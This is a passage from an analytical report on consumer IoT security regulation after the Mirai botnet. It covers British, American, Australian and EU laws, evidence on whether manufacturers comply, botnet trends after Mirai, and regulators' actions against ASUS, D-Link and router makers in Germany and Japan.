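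Officials could draw on existing security advice. The draft's main author had spent years working on mobile phone security, first at Panasonic and then at an industry body, as he recounts in *A Code of Practice for Security in Consumer IoT Products and Services*. The GSMA, the mobile operators' association, already had security guidelines for connected devices, and members of the IoT Security Foundation (2018), another industry group, sat on the government's advisory board. Pandza (2018), an official at the ministry, reported that 13 organisations had between them published 39 recommendations matching the guideline against default passwords, though some of these may date from after Mirai. Still, experts largely agreed on what to do about passwords, but manufacturers lacked a reason to do it.

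The government published the final code of 13 guidelines in October 2018 and gave up on voluntary compliance less than seven months later. In *Margot James speech at the IET conference*, James listed HP, Panasonic and two smaller companies among the code's supporters, but said that many devices on sale still lacked the most basic protections. DCMS's *Consultation on the Government's regulatory proposals regarding consumer Internet of Things (IoT)* (2019) gave the same reason and set out plans for compulsory rules.

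Seven months was a short trial, since even a company that redesigned its cameras as soon as it read the code might not have had them in shops by then. The government still had good grounds for its pessimism, because a voluntary code did not change manufacturers' financial incentives.

DCMS decided to begin with three requirements, drawn from the guidelines at the top of the code:

- Every device must have a unique password, with no reset to a universal factory one.
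- The manufacturer must publish a contact point where people can report security flaws.
- The manufacturer must state the minimum period for which it will provide security updates.

The government gave several reasons for requiring only three of the code's 13 guidelines. It said that imposing all 13 would have burdened manufacturers, especially small ones, and might have discouraged new products. It also wanted rules soon, and thought these three would address many of the most serious risks, citing Mirai as an example. The three were also easier to enforce, because "products either meet these requirements or they do not". An inspector can check whether two cameras have the same password more easily than whether a company has stored customers' data securely enough, which is another of the code's guidelines.

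The rules are easy to test, but only the one on passwords would have stopped the original Mirai. The rule on updates makes manufacturers announce how long they will provide them, but does not require a long period. The code also asked manufacturers to close services that a device does not need, which would have stopped Mirai before it tried any passwords. This was the remedy most like the Windows firewall, but the government left it for later, probably because testing for it requires someone to judge which services a device needs.

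The code meanwhile became the basis of an international standard. ETSI, the European standards body, published a first version in February 2019 that "builds on the Code of Practice", according to a UK Government press release. The full European standard, EN 303 645, followed in June 2020. This mattered because manufacturers sell the same camera in many countries and would much rather design it to one standard than to several.

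Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) Act in December 2022, and its security rules took effect on 29 April 2024. They closely follow the three requirements from 2019. Passwords must be unique to each unit or chosen by the user, and unique passwords must not be easy to guess, for instance because they run in sequence from one unit to the next. Meeting the corresponding parts of EN 303 645 counts as compliance. The government had originally favoured a compulsory security label on the box, but the Act instead requires each product to come with a statement of compliance from its manufacturer.

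The Act is much stronger than California's law in two respects. It places duties on importers and retailers as well as manufacturers, so a company cannot avoid them by putting its brand on someone else's camera. The regulator can also fine a company up to £10 million or 4 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ministers can add requirements without a new Act, and in 2019 DCMS planned to add more of the code gradually.

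### Federal purchasing rules and a stalled label

The US Congress never passed a general security law for consumer devices. Its main response was the IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act, which President Trump signed in December 2020. The law requires NIST to write minimum security standards for the connected devices that federal agencies use, and restricts agencies from buying devices that would prevent them from meeting those standards. It binds agencies rather than manufacturers, so consumers benefit only if manufacturers sell them the same products they sell the government. Senators had introduced an earlier version in August 2017, ten months after the Dyn attack. That bill would have kept fixed passwords out of devices sold to the government, but the final law left such details to NIST.

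For consumers, the federal government chose a voluntary label. Members of Congress were already proposing one by 2018, according to Grande, along with bills that provided only for studies of the industry. The label that exists on paper today, the Cyber Trust Mark, originated in May 2021, when President Biden ordered NIST to draw up criteria for a label. This was part of a broad order on cyber security that followed a breach of government networks through SolarWinds software. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules for the scheme in 2024.

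The scheme then stalled. The FCC paused it in June 2025 over concerns about links to China at UL Solutions, the testing company it had chosen to lead the work, and UL Solutions stepped down that December (Neenan, 2026). FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) announced a replacement in April 2026. The agency's staff were then still reviewing the first recommendations on standards and tests, and had not yet published them for comment. According to an earlier FCC notice, another approved administrator had also withdrawn. Nine and a half years after the Dyn attack, manufacturers still could not put the label on a product. California's label route has therefore been of little practical use so far, because the Cyber Trust Mark was the obvious candidate for it.

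### Australia and the European Union

Australia closely followed Britain's approach. It published a voluntary code with 13 principles in 2020, then passed the Cyber Security Act in 2024. Its rules for smart devices took effect on 4 March 2026 and cover the same three subjects as Britain's: passwords, a way to report flaws and a stated period for updates. Suppliers must provide a statement of compliance, and the government can order a company to fix a breach, stop selling a product or recall it.

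The European Union first used its existing law on radio equipment, which governs almost anything with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Since 1 August 2025, the rules have required internet-connected devices to avoid harming networks or misusing their resources, for example by flooding a website with traffic. They also require many of these devices to protect personal data, and those that handle payments to guard against fraud.

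The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes a good deal further than British law, which requires manufacturers to say how long updates will last but not to provide them. The Act covers software as well as hardware, and it will require manufacturers to ship products with secure settings and to fix flaws during a support period, normally at least five years.

The EU is introducing these duties in stages. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that the reporting rules began on 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix is available. Manufacturers send these notices through a single website run by ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, and described in its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. The full design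 rules were still scheduled for December 2027. They will not apply to products that reach the market before then, but the reporting duty already covers older models that are still on sale.

### How much these laws owe to Mirai

The table measures each delay from the Dyn attack of 21 October 2016.

| Measure | Took effect | Delay | Duty on passwords | Duty on updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB-327 | January 2020 | 3 years 2 months | Unique or user-set password counts as reasonable | None |
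| US purchasing law | December 2020 | 4 years 1 month | Left to NIST | Left to NIST |
| UK, PSTI Act | April 2024 | 7 years 6 months | Unique or user-set | State how long they will last |
| EU radio equipment rules | August 2025 | 8 years 9 months | General duty to protect networks | No fixed period |
| Australia, smart device rules | March 2026 | 9 years 4 months | Unique or user-set | State how long they will last |
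| EU, Cyber Resilience Act | December 2027 (planned) | 11 years 1 month | Secure default settings | Provide them, normally for at least five years |

Only California's law and the American purchasing law came within five years of the attack on Dyn. The attack was no longer news when the British rules took effect, so public alarm about it is very unlikely to have been their main cause.

The case for Mirai's influence is strongest in California, where a sponsor named her bill after botnets and the password clause survived while the privacy duties did not. In Britain the attack probably changed the government's priorities more than the direction of its policy. *Secure by Design* was part of a five-year cyber security strategy published on 1 November 2016, eleven days after the Dyn attack. The strategy aimed to make most online products secure by default, and officials must have written much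 of it before the attack. But Mirai gave them a simple example of the harm that shared passwords could lead to, and they used it in 2018 and again when they chose the first compulsory rules in 2019.

Mirai's connection to legislation is weaker elsewhere. Australia borrowed most of its text from the British, who had already responded to the botnet with three testable rules. When the European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022, it illustrated the problem with later attacks such as WannaCry. These governments might well have legislated without Mirai, since insecure toys, ransomware and spying scandals also gave them reasons to act.

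Kingdon's theory explains the speed of California's response fairly well, because the remedy was cheap, experts agreed on it and a lawmaker was ready to sponsor it. It explains the British and European laws less well, because the policy window would have had to stay open for most of a decade. A better explanation is that ministries and standards bodies were already working on product security when the crisis came. Their staff kept drafting after the news coverage ended, and each finished document gave the next government something to copy.

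## Whether the device security laws changed products and reduced attacks

By December 2026 California's law had been in force for almost seven years, Britain's for two and a half, and Australia's for nine months. Most of the evidence on whether manufacturers obey such laws comes from Britain, because its three duties (on passwords, flaw reports and update periods) are specific enough for outsiders to check. The longest run of data covers the duty on flaw reports, which would have done little to stop Mirai.

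### A way to report flaws

A vulnerability disclosure policy is a page on a manufacturer's website that explains how security researchers can report a flaw and what will happen next. Copper Horse, a British security consultancy, has checked since 2018 whether makers of popular connected devices have one. Its latest report, *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026), found a policy at 199 of 491 manufacturers in 2025. David Rogers, one of the report's four authors, also drafted Britain's code of practice, so Copper Horse has a stake in the subject. But it publishes its full dataset, which anyone can check against the manufacturers' websites.

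| Year | Manufacturers with a policy | British rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.70% | Voluntary code published |
| 2019 | 13.30% | Government proposes compulsory rules |
| 2020 | 18.90% | |
| 2021 | 21.60% | |
| 2022 | 27.11% | Parliament passes the Act in December |
| 2023 | 23.99% | |
| 2024 | 35.59% | Rules take effect in April |
| 2025 | 40.53% | |

Much of the apparent jump in the share in 2024, when the British rules took effect, probably comes from a change in the sample. Copper Horse greatly expanded its list of manufacturers in 2023, which lowered the share that year and made the next rise look steeper. Between 2022 and 2024 the share rose by about 4.2 points a year, close to the average of 4.4 points a year over the previous four years.

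In their 2022 edition, the researchers extended the existing trend and predicted a figure slightly below 40 percent for 2025. The actual figure was 40.53 percent, so the rules seem to have added very little to a rise that was already happening. The code and the threat of a law may have contributed to the earlier rise, since manufacturers that expect a rule may well comply early. But the headline figure cannot separate that effect from a general improvement in the industry's habits.

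The law appears more effective under a stricter test. British law also requires manufacturers to state when they will acknowledge a vulnerability report and send updates on it, which few would do without a reason, so Copper Horse counts the manufacturers that have both a disclosure policy and a timetable. In 2025, 136 of the 491 manufacturers (27.70 percent) had both, up from about 21 percent in 2024. The share had more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. Panesar and colleagues also noticed that some new policies cited the British Act or appeared in the legal compliance section of a website. The law probably led some manufacturers to write a policy and others to improve the one they had.

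The remaining 72 percent are not all breaking British law. The list comes from shops around the world, and some of its manufacturers may not sell in Britain. A check of individual retailers better reflects what British shoppers can buy. For each chain, the researchers looked at whether up to 15 of the most popular manufacturers of connected products had a policy.

| Retailers | Manufacturers with a policy, 2024 | Manufacturers with a policy, 2025 |
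|---|---|---|
| Six in Britain | 55 of 75 (73%) | 70 of 81 (86%) |
| Five in the EU | 43 of 70 (61%) | 58 of 75 (77%) |
| Three in the US | 29 of 64 (45%) | 35 of 45 (78%) |

At the British chains Currys, John Lewis and Argos, all 15 manufacturers had a policy. British retailers had the highest share in both years, as one would expect if the law worked, especially since it makes retailers responsible for what they stock. Yet on Amazon's British site, which is subject to the same law, only 9 of 15 manufacturers had one.

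The American shops improved most, although no American law requires makers of consumer devices to have such a policy. Part of that rise comes from a change of method. The researchers checked 29 manufacturers at Walmart in 2024 but only the top 15 in 2025, and popular brands are more likely to have a policy. The rest may come from foreign laws, because a manufacturer that writes a policy for Britain puts it on a website that Americans can read too. This helps American buyers, but it makes the United States a poor comparison group for measuring the British law's effect.

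Companies that make connected devices for businesses are much more likely than consumer brands to have a policy. In a separate sample, 44 of 48 had one. Business customers often have security staff who ask about these policies before signing a contract, so the gap fits the earlier argument that manufacturers neglect security partly because ordinary buyers cannot judge it.

Turnover among manufacturers suggests that progress will stay slow. Of the 68 manufacturers that Copper Horse added in 2025, only 16 (24 percent) had a policy, compared with 43 percent of those already on the list. Another 35 had left the market or disappeared, so regulators have to keep persuading new companies. Panesar and colleagues expect every manufacturer to have a policy by about 2040 at the current pace, though they think the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will speed this up.

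A policy for reporting security flaws also has to work. Tefal's product manuals gave the address of a reporting page, but by 2025 the page no longer loaded. HackerOne, which handles flaw reports for manufacturers, publishes how often each manufacturer responds within the recommended time. The figure was 33 percent for the barbecue maker Weber and 11 percent for the exercise bike maker Peloton.

### Products on sale when the British rules began

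The British government commissioned a survey of manufacturers in the months before its rules took effect. *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), from DSIT, the ministry that then ran the policy, reports answers from 33 of the 394 manufacturers the researchers had identified. Seventeen had introduced the password rule for all their products, 19 had a public contact for flaw reports, and only 9 stated how long they would provide updates. For each rule, at least 85 percent thought they were likely to comply by the deadline.

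These answers probably make the industry look better than it was. Some companies declined to take part because they feared the consequences of admitting they did not comply. The researchers also looked for public evidence on 70 companies and found at least partial compliance with the password rule at 32. They found a proper contact for flaw reports at only 24, a much lower share than in the survey. For 34 companies, they could not tell whether any information on updates existed.

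Manufacturers told the researchers that most of the rules were straightforward, except the one on updates, because a device may contain parts from several suppliers that each end support at a different time. Their main complaint was about the deadline. The Act covers products still on sale, even those made years earlier, so companies feared having to scrap old stock.

SafeShark, a British company, checked 124 products as the rules came into force and said that 92 of them, or 74 percent, did not comply. According to Vigilance Security Magazine's *SafeShark exposes alarming non-compliance rates in connected consumer devices*, only a quarter of the product websites gave the required end date for security support. SafeShark sells compliance testing, so it benefits when manufacturers worry about failing.

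The regulator's figure was almost the same, however, which makes SafeShark's result more believable. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), which enforces the Act, assessed 82 devices in the year to March 2025 and found some non-compliance in 75 percent of those the law covered. It also checked the disclosure policies of 152 manufacturers and had to advise more than half of them about the requirements.

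The figures show that a deadline and a large maximum fine were not enough to make most manufacturers follow three fairly simple rules on time. They do not show that three-quarters of devices were easy to hijack. A camera fails if its maker leaves the support date off a web page, even if its password is strong, and neither organisation gave a separate failure rate for passwords. OPSS also chooses its targets by risk, so its 82 devices may have been worse than average.

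### Whether shared passwords have disappeared

The password rule matters most against a botnet like Mirai, and the evidence on it is more encouraging but much more limited. In *Am I Just Dumb?* (2026), van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues at Delft University of Technology asked 28 people to follow official advice to change a device's default password and check for updates. The six devices, all from Amazon's bestseller lists of January 2025, were a smart plug, a hygrometer, a doorbell chime, a speaker, a printer and an indoor camera. Each person tried both tasks on three devices, for 168 sessions in total.

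Before the sessions, the researchers searched the devices, apps, manuals and public sources for publicly known factory passwords and found none. The printer's factory PIN was different on every unit and printed on a label inside the cartridge door. The camera had an optional local login that was off by default. The researchers found no local login on the other four devices but did not rule one out.

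Six devices are too few to show that shared passwords have become rare. Which? had found default passwords in 9.9 percent of the products it tested up to January 2021. If one device in ten still had one, a random sample of six would contain none 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶). Even if the true rate were 39 percent, about one sample in twenty would contain none. These six were also bestsellers, and several came from large brands such as Amazon and HP, which have more to lose from a scandal than an unknown importer.

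Even if shared passwords have declined, the study cannot show why. The devices went on sale in the Netherlands before the EU's radio equipment rules applied, so any legal pressure came from those approaching rules or from places such as California and Britain. Manufacturers could also have been following the European standard, or they may just have changed how people use their products. Owners now control many devices through a phone app and an online account, so the devices don't need a factory password. A manufacturer may prefer this commercially because an account keeps it in contact with the customer. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare many models from before and after each law, including models sold only in countries without such a law.

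The study gives better evidence on whether advice can substitute for a safeguard. In 50 of the 84 password sessions, the participant ended up at the password for an online account, which the advice did not cover. In 49 of those 50, they believed they had followed the advice. In 33 sessions, they found no password setting. The researchers had told people that some settings might not exist, but nobody concluded that the advice did not apply, and many blamed themselves. This supports the case for putting the duty on manufacturers, since owners could not tell whether they had a problem to fix.

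### Inspections without penalties

By law, OPSS can order a company to comply, stop selling a product or recall it, and can fine it, including a further daily fine while a breach continues. OPSS's *Consumer connectable product security regulations* (2024) says it publishes the details of every such notice it serves, so its public record is a reasonable guide to how it has used these powers.

That record contains no case under the Act in the first 23 months. The four six-month OPSS lists from April 2024 to March 2026 include no notice or fine for breaking the device security rules. OPSS sometimes adds entries late, so a few actions could be missing, but there clearly weren't many penalties.

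OPSS continued its inspections in the year to March 2026, completing more than 100 product assessments and checking over 200 disclosure policies, according to its *Delivery Report 2025/26*. It described its work as supporting companies to correct problems and "building evidence for future enforcement". A year earlier it had promised to review whether the companies it warned had acted. It gave no failure rate with the new figures, so it is hard to know whether its advice worked.

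There is a reasonable case for starting with quiet warnings, because the rules were new, many manufacturers were confused about which products they covered, and a warning can get a missing web page published faster than a legal dispute can. But OPSS has been much tougher on other products, including over paperwork. In August 2024 it ordered a stove maker to produce technical documents, and two months later, after the company did not respond, OPSS banned it from putting ten models on the market.

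OPSS's work on toughened glass for buildings is an even better comparison, because compliance was also very poor. Inspectors visited 28 manufacturers without warning, and none could at first produce a compliant declaration of how its glass performed. OPSS served nine notices banning the sale of products and reported in March 2026 that companies were addressing 90 percent of the serious problems. One company that received a notice on 30 May 2025 had satisfied the inspectors by 3 June.

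The difference probably reflects how OPSS ranks risks. It is a general product regulator, and in the same period it was dealing with tumble dryers that could catch fire and bottle holders that could choke babies. A camera with a weak password is very unlikely to kill its owner, and the website it helps to attack may be in another country. Manufacturers have little reason to secure cameras because the harm falls on other people, and OPSS may give cameras lower priority for the same reason.

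California's law is harder to judge. It does not seem to have led to a widely known case, but this is weaker evidence than the British lists, since a settlement or a warning letter from a local prosecutor might attract little notice. Outside the password clause, the law's vague wording also makes cases hard to bring.

The British government has begun to ask whether its Act works. In August 2026, TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026) invited companies to a discussion with officials, who were gathering views for an interim review. The topics included costs, benefits to consumers and how Britain should respond to the EU's stricter rules. Officials could use the review to publish failure rates for each duty, which would be more useful than another count of inspections.

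### Botnets ten years after Mirai

The largest attacks are now far bigger than those of 2016. In May 2025 a botnet named Aisuru hit Brian Krebs's site for less than a minute with 6.3 terabits per second, ten times as much as Mirai had sent in 2016. Aisuru's operators built it on Mirai's published code and infected the same kinds of devices, mainly routers, cameras and video recorders. Late in 2025 Cloudflare, a company that filters attack traffic for websites, recorded an attack of 31.4 terabits per second, about fifty times the size of the 2016 one. Cloudflare attributed the attack to Aisuru and a related botnet, Kimwolf.

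KrebsOnSecurity reported in January 2026 that Kimwolf had infected more than two million devices, many of them cheap, unofficial Android TV boxes. Kimwolf's operators reached them through residential proxy services, which rent out the internet connections of ordinary homes. Once inside a home network, they looked for boxes whose makers had left a developer service switched on without a password. A home router normally blocks outsiders from reaching such a service, but the proxy let the attackers connect from inside the network.

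The size of an attack is a poor measure of the harm it does. The 31.4-terabit attack lasted 35 seconds and Cloudflare blocked it automatically, whereas Krebs's site was down for nearly four days in 2016. Companies that sell protection have greatly expanded their networks, so a well-protected target may suffer less than it would have ten years ago. But potential victims paid for this improvement, and it does little for small sites that cannot afford protection.

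Much of the old problem remains. *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler blocked more than 7.4 million transfers of malware involving connected devices between September 2025 and August 2026. Routers and cameras were the targets of more than 93 percent of the attacks aimed at particular devices. The Mirai family made up 92.9 percent of the distinct malware samples Zscaler saw. Some attackers were still trying to exploit a 13-year-old flaw in Linksys routers, which was already known three years before Mirai existed.

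Zscaler sells security services, and its figures come from the traffic of its customers, many of them companies, so home networks may look different. Its researchers thought the Linksys traffic came from attackers scanning for routers that might still be vulnerable, but scanning does not show how many such routers the attackers found. A single chemical manufacturer attracted so many attacks that Germany overtook the United States as the top target. The data are good evidence that attackers still find it worthwhile to look for old devices, but the data cannot show whether infections are rising or falling.

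### How products can improve while attacks grow

Products can become more secure while botnets grow, mainly because the laws apply to devices on sale, while attackers can use any device that is still online.

Suppose a country has 10 million cameras, of which 10 percent, or 1 million, have a shared password. A new law cuts that proportion to 2 percent among new cameras. Each year owners throw away 1 million of the old cameras and buy 2 million new ones. After two years, 800,000 of the 8 million remaining old cameras and 80,000 of the 4 million new ones have a shared password, so attackers can still log in to 880,000 cameras. The law has made new cameras 80 percent less likely to have the flaw, but the number of vulnerable cameras has fallen by only 12 percent. If home upload speeds have tripled in the meantime, those 880,000 cameras can together send more than two and a half times as much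 traffic as the original 1 million could.

The numbers are invented, but any rule that covers only new products takes time to have its full effect, especially when people keep the products for years. Because of this delay, the growth of Aisuru does not show that the British law failed, and botnets might have grown faster without it. A fair test would compare infection rates among devices sold in Britain before and after April 2024, but neither attack sizes nor Zscaler's counts provide those rates.

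Attackers have also changed their methods, as Antonakakis and colleagues expected in 2017. The most common technique in Zscaler's data was command injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction inside ordinary input. A router's settings page might let the owner enter an internet address to test the connection. If the software passes that text straight to the operating system, an attacker can add a command after the address and the router will run it. When the faulty page does not ask for a login, a unique password offers no protection. Fixing the flaw takes an update, which neither British nor Australian law requires manufacturers to provide. A router may also keep working for years after even a generous support period ends.

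A good disclosure policy can be a poor guide to this risk. In 2025, 81 percent of networking equipment makers had one, compared with 33 percent of home security product makers, according to Panesar and colleagues. Yet routers were the most frequent target in Zscaler's data. A manufacturer can have an excellent system for reporting flaws in its current models while attackers exploit a model it stopped supporting long ago.

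Some products have no manufacturer that a regulator could easily contact. The Copper Horse researchers found an unbranded vehicle tracker on Walmart's website. Another connected product carried the brand Teewix, whose website sold trousers. That product later disappeared from Walmart's site, and the Teewix site stopped loading. Such goods can reach buyers easily because most brands now sell through online marketplaces. DSIT found that 88 percent of the 416 brands it identified in Britain did so.

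A regulator can still act against the marketplace. When OPSS ordered a Chinese seller to recall a magnetic toy in April 2025, the marketplace Fruugo removed the listing. The same approach could work for an insecure TV box, though the seller may return under another name. In July 2025, Parliament passed another law, which lets ministers place product safety duties directly on marketplaces, and by March 2026 the government was consulting on how to use it.

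National borders limit what any one country's laws can achieve. Only 35 percent of manufacturers based in Asia had a disclosure policy in 2025, almost the same as the year before, while the share among those based in Europe rose from 40 to 47 percent. That is a poor sign for countries without device security laws, because they benefit only if manufacturers improve the products they sell everywhere.

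Unlike the British rules, the EU's planned duty to provide updates would help with unpatched flaws, but it will take just as long for the devices it covers to replace older ones in people's homes. A camera that reaches a European shop in November 2027, a month before the duty begins, could still be in use ten years later.

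## Router password scandals and the response of regulators

Regulators were dealing with insecure routers before Mirai appeared. The United States first pursued individual companies, then in 2026 barred almost all new foreign models. Germany wrote a voluntary guideline after a large outage, and Japan began trying weak passwords on its citizens' devices.

### Why attackers want routers and owners neglect them

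A home router carries traffic between the internet and every device in the house, and it normally blocks connections that outsiders try to start. It is always on, and anyone on the internet can send messages to its address. An attacker who takes it over can add it to a botnet or hide by sending traffic through it, because websites tend to block traffic from home connections less often than traffic from rented servers.

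The attacker can also target the household. One of a router's settings determines which server looks up the numerical addresses of websites. If an attacker changes it to their own server, someone who types in their bank's web address can end up at a fake site. Antivirus software on the person's laptop may find nothing wrong, because nothing on the laptop has changed.

Most routers have two passwords, which people easily confuse. The Wi-Fi password lets a phone or laptop join the network. The administrator password opens the router's settings, and many owners never need it. In a 2018 survey of British internet users by the comparison site Broadband Genie, 82 percent had never changed the administrator password and 86 percent had never updated the router's software. This is understandable, because an update often required owners to find the settings page, log in and cut off the household's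 internet for a few minutes to fix a problem they hadn't noticed. Many people also got the router from their internet provider and assumed that the provider looked after it.

### The ASUS case

In February 2014, some owners of ASUS routers found a text file on their storage drives from hackers, warning that anyone online could open their documents. According to the trade site everything RF, the hackers also published the addresses of 12,937 vulnerable routers and the logins for 3,131 accounts with AiCloud, an ASUS service for reaching files at home over the internet.

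The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, investigated and found several problems. ASUS had given every router the user name "admin" and the password "admin", and let owners keep them. A flaw in AiCloud let anyone skip the login page by typing in a particular web address, so a better password would not have protected the files. A second file-sharing service, AiDisk, made the owner's drive public by default without explaining this. The FTC also alleged that the router's update tool often showed the software as up to date when a newer version with important security fixes was available.

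The FTC's summary of its case against ASUS, *ASUSTeK Computer, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (Federal Register, 2016), describes a man who kept his family's tax returns and social security numbers on a drive attached to his router. He said identity thieves used them to run up thousands of dollars in fraudulent charges. In April 2015, a researcher found attackers changing the settings of vulnerable routers, including many ASUS models, to redirect the owners' web traffic.

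The United States had no law on router security, so the FTC relied on a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices and accused ASUS of both. A practice is deceptive if it misleads buyers, and ASUS had advertised that its routers would protect a home network from hackers. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

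ASUS settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* took effect in July 2016 and lasts until at least July 2036. It forbids ASUS from misleading people about security and requires a written security programme that covers design, testing, default settings and reports of flaws. ASUS must tell owners about security updates and let them register for direct alerts when they set up a router. An outside professional must assess the programme after the first 180 days and then every two years.

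The order included no fine, but ASUS could face a penalty of up to $16,000 for each later violation. The order also did not explicitly ban shared passwords. ASUS had to consider the risks of its default settings and adopt "reasonable safeguards", a much less precise duty than the later British rule. Although the assessments continue for twenty years, ASUS had to send only the first one to the FTC. It keeps the others on file and must hand them over if the agency asks, so the order's value depends heavily on whether FTC staff still ask for them years later.

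### The D-Link case and the limits of consumer law

The FTC sued another router maker, D-Link Systems, in 2017. D-Link had promised "advanced network security", but the FTC alleged that its camera software had a built-in login with "guest" as both the user name and password, and that its mobile app stored login details as readable text. Unlike ASUS, D-Link fought the case in court.

Judge James Donato issued a mixed ruling that September, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2017), a law firm's blog. He rejected D-Link's arguments that the FTC had no authority over data security and that the agency had to publish specific standards before suing. He also let three of the five deception claims go ahead. But he dismissed the unfairness claim because the FTC had not identified any consumer who had been harmed and had alleged too few facts to show that harm was likely. He allowed the agency to revise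 the dismissed claims.

The ruling exposed two weaknesses in using consumer law this way. One of the failed deception claims relied on a brochure that advertised a "surveillance camera" without mentioning digital security. Deception is hard to prove when a company has promised nothing about security, so these claims work best against companies that advertise it. An unfairness claim doesn't depend on such promises, but it requires injury to consumers, and botnets mostly harm people other than the device's owners. That externality makes botnets hard to prevent, and it means consumer law is better suited to harms such as stolen tax returns.

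As a partial solution, Donato suggested that paying for a device less secure than advertised could itself count as a substantial injury. That would help misled buyers, but it again depends on what the company advertised.

D-Link settled in July 2019, two years after the FTC sued. CyberScoop's *FTC settles with device maker D-Link, requires 'comprehensive' security effort* reported that it paid no financial penalty. D-Link Systems (2019) stressed that the order did not find it liable and said it would "continue" its existing security programme, which suggests that it did not expect to change much. Still, the terms were stricter than those for ASUS, and a follow-up FTC article lists several of the additions.

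| | ASUS, 2016 | D-Link, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessments | Every two years for 20 years | Every two years for 10 years |
| Choice of assessor | Must have listed qualifications or FTC approval | Must have FTC approval |
| Evidence | Assessor describes the safeguards and certifies that they work | Assessor must also cite specific evidence, not just management's word |
| Updates | Tell owners about them | Also install them automatically on devices that allow it |
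| Senior manager's yearly certification | Not required | Required |

Part of the reason was probably that in 2018 an appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required reasonable security without specifying what the company had to do. The ASUS order is somewhat vague in the same way, so it could be hard to enforce if ASUS contested a penalty.

Each order also binds only one company. By 2019, after five years of work, the FTC had bound two router makers to long-term duties, but their competitors had no such obligations. Other companies may have improved their products to avoid a similar case, but a small importer with no brand to protect had little reason to fear one.

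### Thousands of ASUS routers hijacked in 2025

In March 2025 the security company GreyNoise discovered that attackers were secretly taking control of ASUS routers. They got in by guessing weak passwords or using older flaws that let them skip the login. They then exploited a flaw in AiProtection, a security feature, to run their own commands, and used the router's ordinary settings to switch on a remote login service and add a key that only they held. The router kept these settings after an update, so patching the flaw could leave the attackers' access in place.

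Censys, a company that scans the internet, estimated the number of hijacked routers by looking for that login service on the unusual port the attackers used. It counted 6,622 at the start of January, 10,454 at the peak on 7 May and 4,504 on 28 May. About a fifth of the routers in the last count were in the United States. Security Affairs quotes GreyNoise's finding that the attackers' access survived restarts and updates. ASUS (2025) told owners to update the software, reset the router to its factory settings and choose a strong password.

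Hackers reached about 12,900 drives through ASUS routers in 2014 and controlled more than 10,000 of the routers in 2025, but these figures do not show that the order failed. The order requires a reasonable security programme, not flawless routers, and even very careful companies ship software with mistakes. The first figure counts drives and the second counts routers, and neither measures the proportion of ASUS routers affected. The order also covers routers marketed to Americans, whereas most of the hijacked ones were abroad.

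Some details look bad for ASUS. Weak passwords still worked nine years after the order, and some of the attack code targeted two older models in their default configuration. The order required ASUS to manage the risks of both existing and new products, specifically including their default settings. However, owners may have chosen some of the weak passwords themselves, and ASUS cannot force people to replace old routers.

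A fair test of the ASUS order would compare hijacking rates among router models designed before and after 2016, and then compare ASUS with similar companies that had no order. The closest comparison is a 2020 study by FKIE, a German Fraunhofer institute, of the software in 127 home routers from seven brands. ASUS and Netgear did better in some respects than D-Link, Linksys, TP-Link and Zyxel. This mildly suggests that the order helped, but Netgear did about as well without one. The order has persisted, but there is little evidence that it made ASUS routers safer than they would otherwise have been.

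### Germany's voluntary guideline

On 27 November 2016, about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers began to lose their internet, telephone or television service. A new variant of Mirai was searching for a maintenance channel that providers use to configure customers' routers remotely. On some models, this channel let it take over the router without a password. Telekom's routers were not vulnerable to the infection, but the flood of messages crashed many of them. The attackers probably did not intend to cause an outage, since a crashed router is useless to a botnet.

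Telekom filtered the traffic and distributed new software within days. It could do this because it managed many of the routers itself, much as Microsoft could change settings on Windows computers. A provider in this position can protect customers who have never opened the settings page, and it has good reason to, because it has to answer their calls when the internet goes down.

The government's response took two years. In November 2018 the BSI, Germany's federal cyber security office, published a technical guideline for home routers. The BSI asked manufacturers to set a Wi-Fi password of at least 20 digits that nobody could work out from the model name or similar information, to limit the services a router offers, and to provide a way to install updates. The limit on services addressed the cause of the outage more directly than any rule about passwords.

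Manufacturers could ignore the guideline. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, and the developers of OpenWrt, free replacement software for routers, also thought its requirements were too weak. They wanted every manufacturer to state before purchase how long it would provide security updates, and to let owners install other software once those updates ended. Allowing other software would have helped protect routers already in use, since owners could keep an abandoned router safe without buying a new one.

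The FKIE study appeared about a year and a half after the guideline. All 127 routers it examined had flaws, and 46 had received no security update in the previous year. AVM, a German company, did best on most measures, but it already had a good reputation for updates before 2018, so the guideline probably had little to do with its results. Germany later based a voluntary security label on the guideline. Security requirements became binding only in 2025, under the EU's radio equipment rules.

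### Japan's scans

Japan found out how many of its citizens' devices had weak passwords by trying to log in to them. This would normally have been a crime, but in 2018 parliament changed the law to let NICT, a government research institute, do it for five years. The government was worried about attacks during the Tokyo Olympics, then planned for 2020.

The programme, called NOTICE, began in February 2019. NICT tried about 100 common combinations of user names and passwords on devices reachable from the internet. When one worked, NICT told the customer's internet provider, which contacted the customer. Customers therefore learned that their own devices were vulnerable, which they could not have learned from general advice to the public.

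| Results announced | Addresses covered | Devices that asked for a login | Successful logins reported to providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | About 90 million | 31,000 to 42,000 | 147 |
| May 2020, for the year to March 2020 | About 110 million | About 100,000 | 2,249 |

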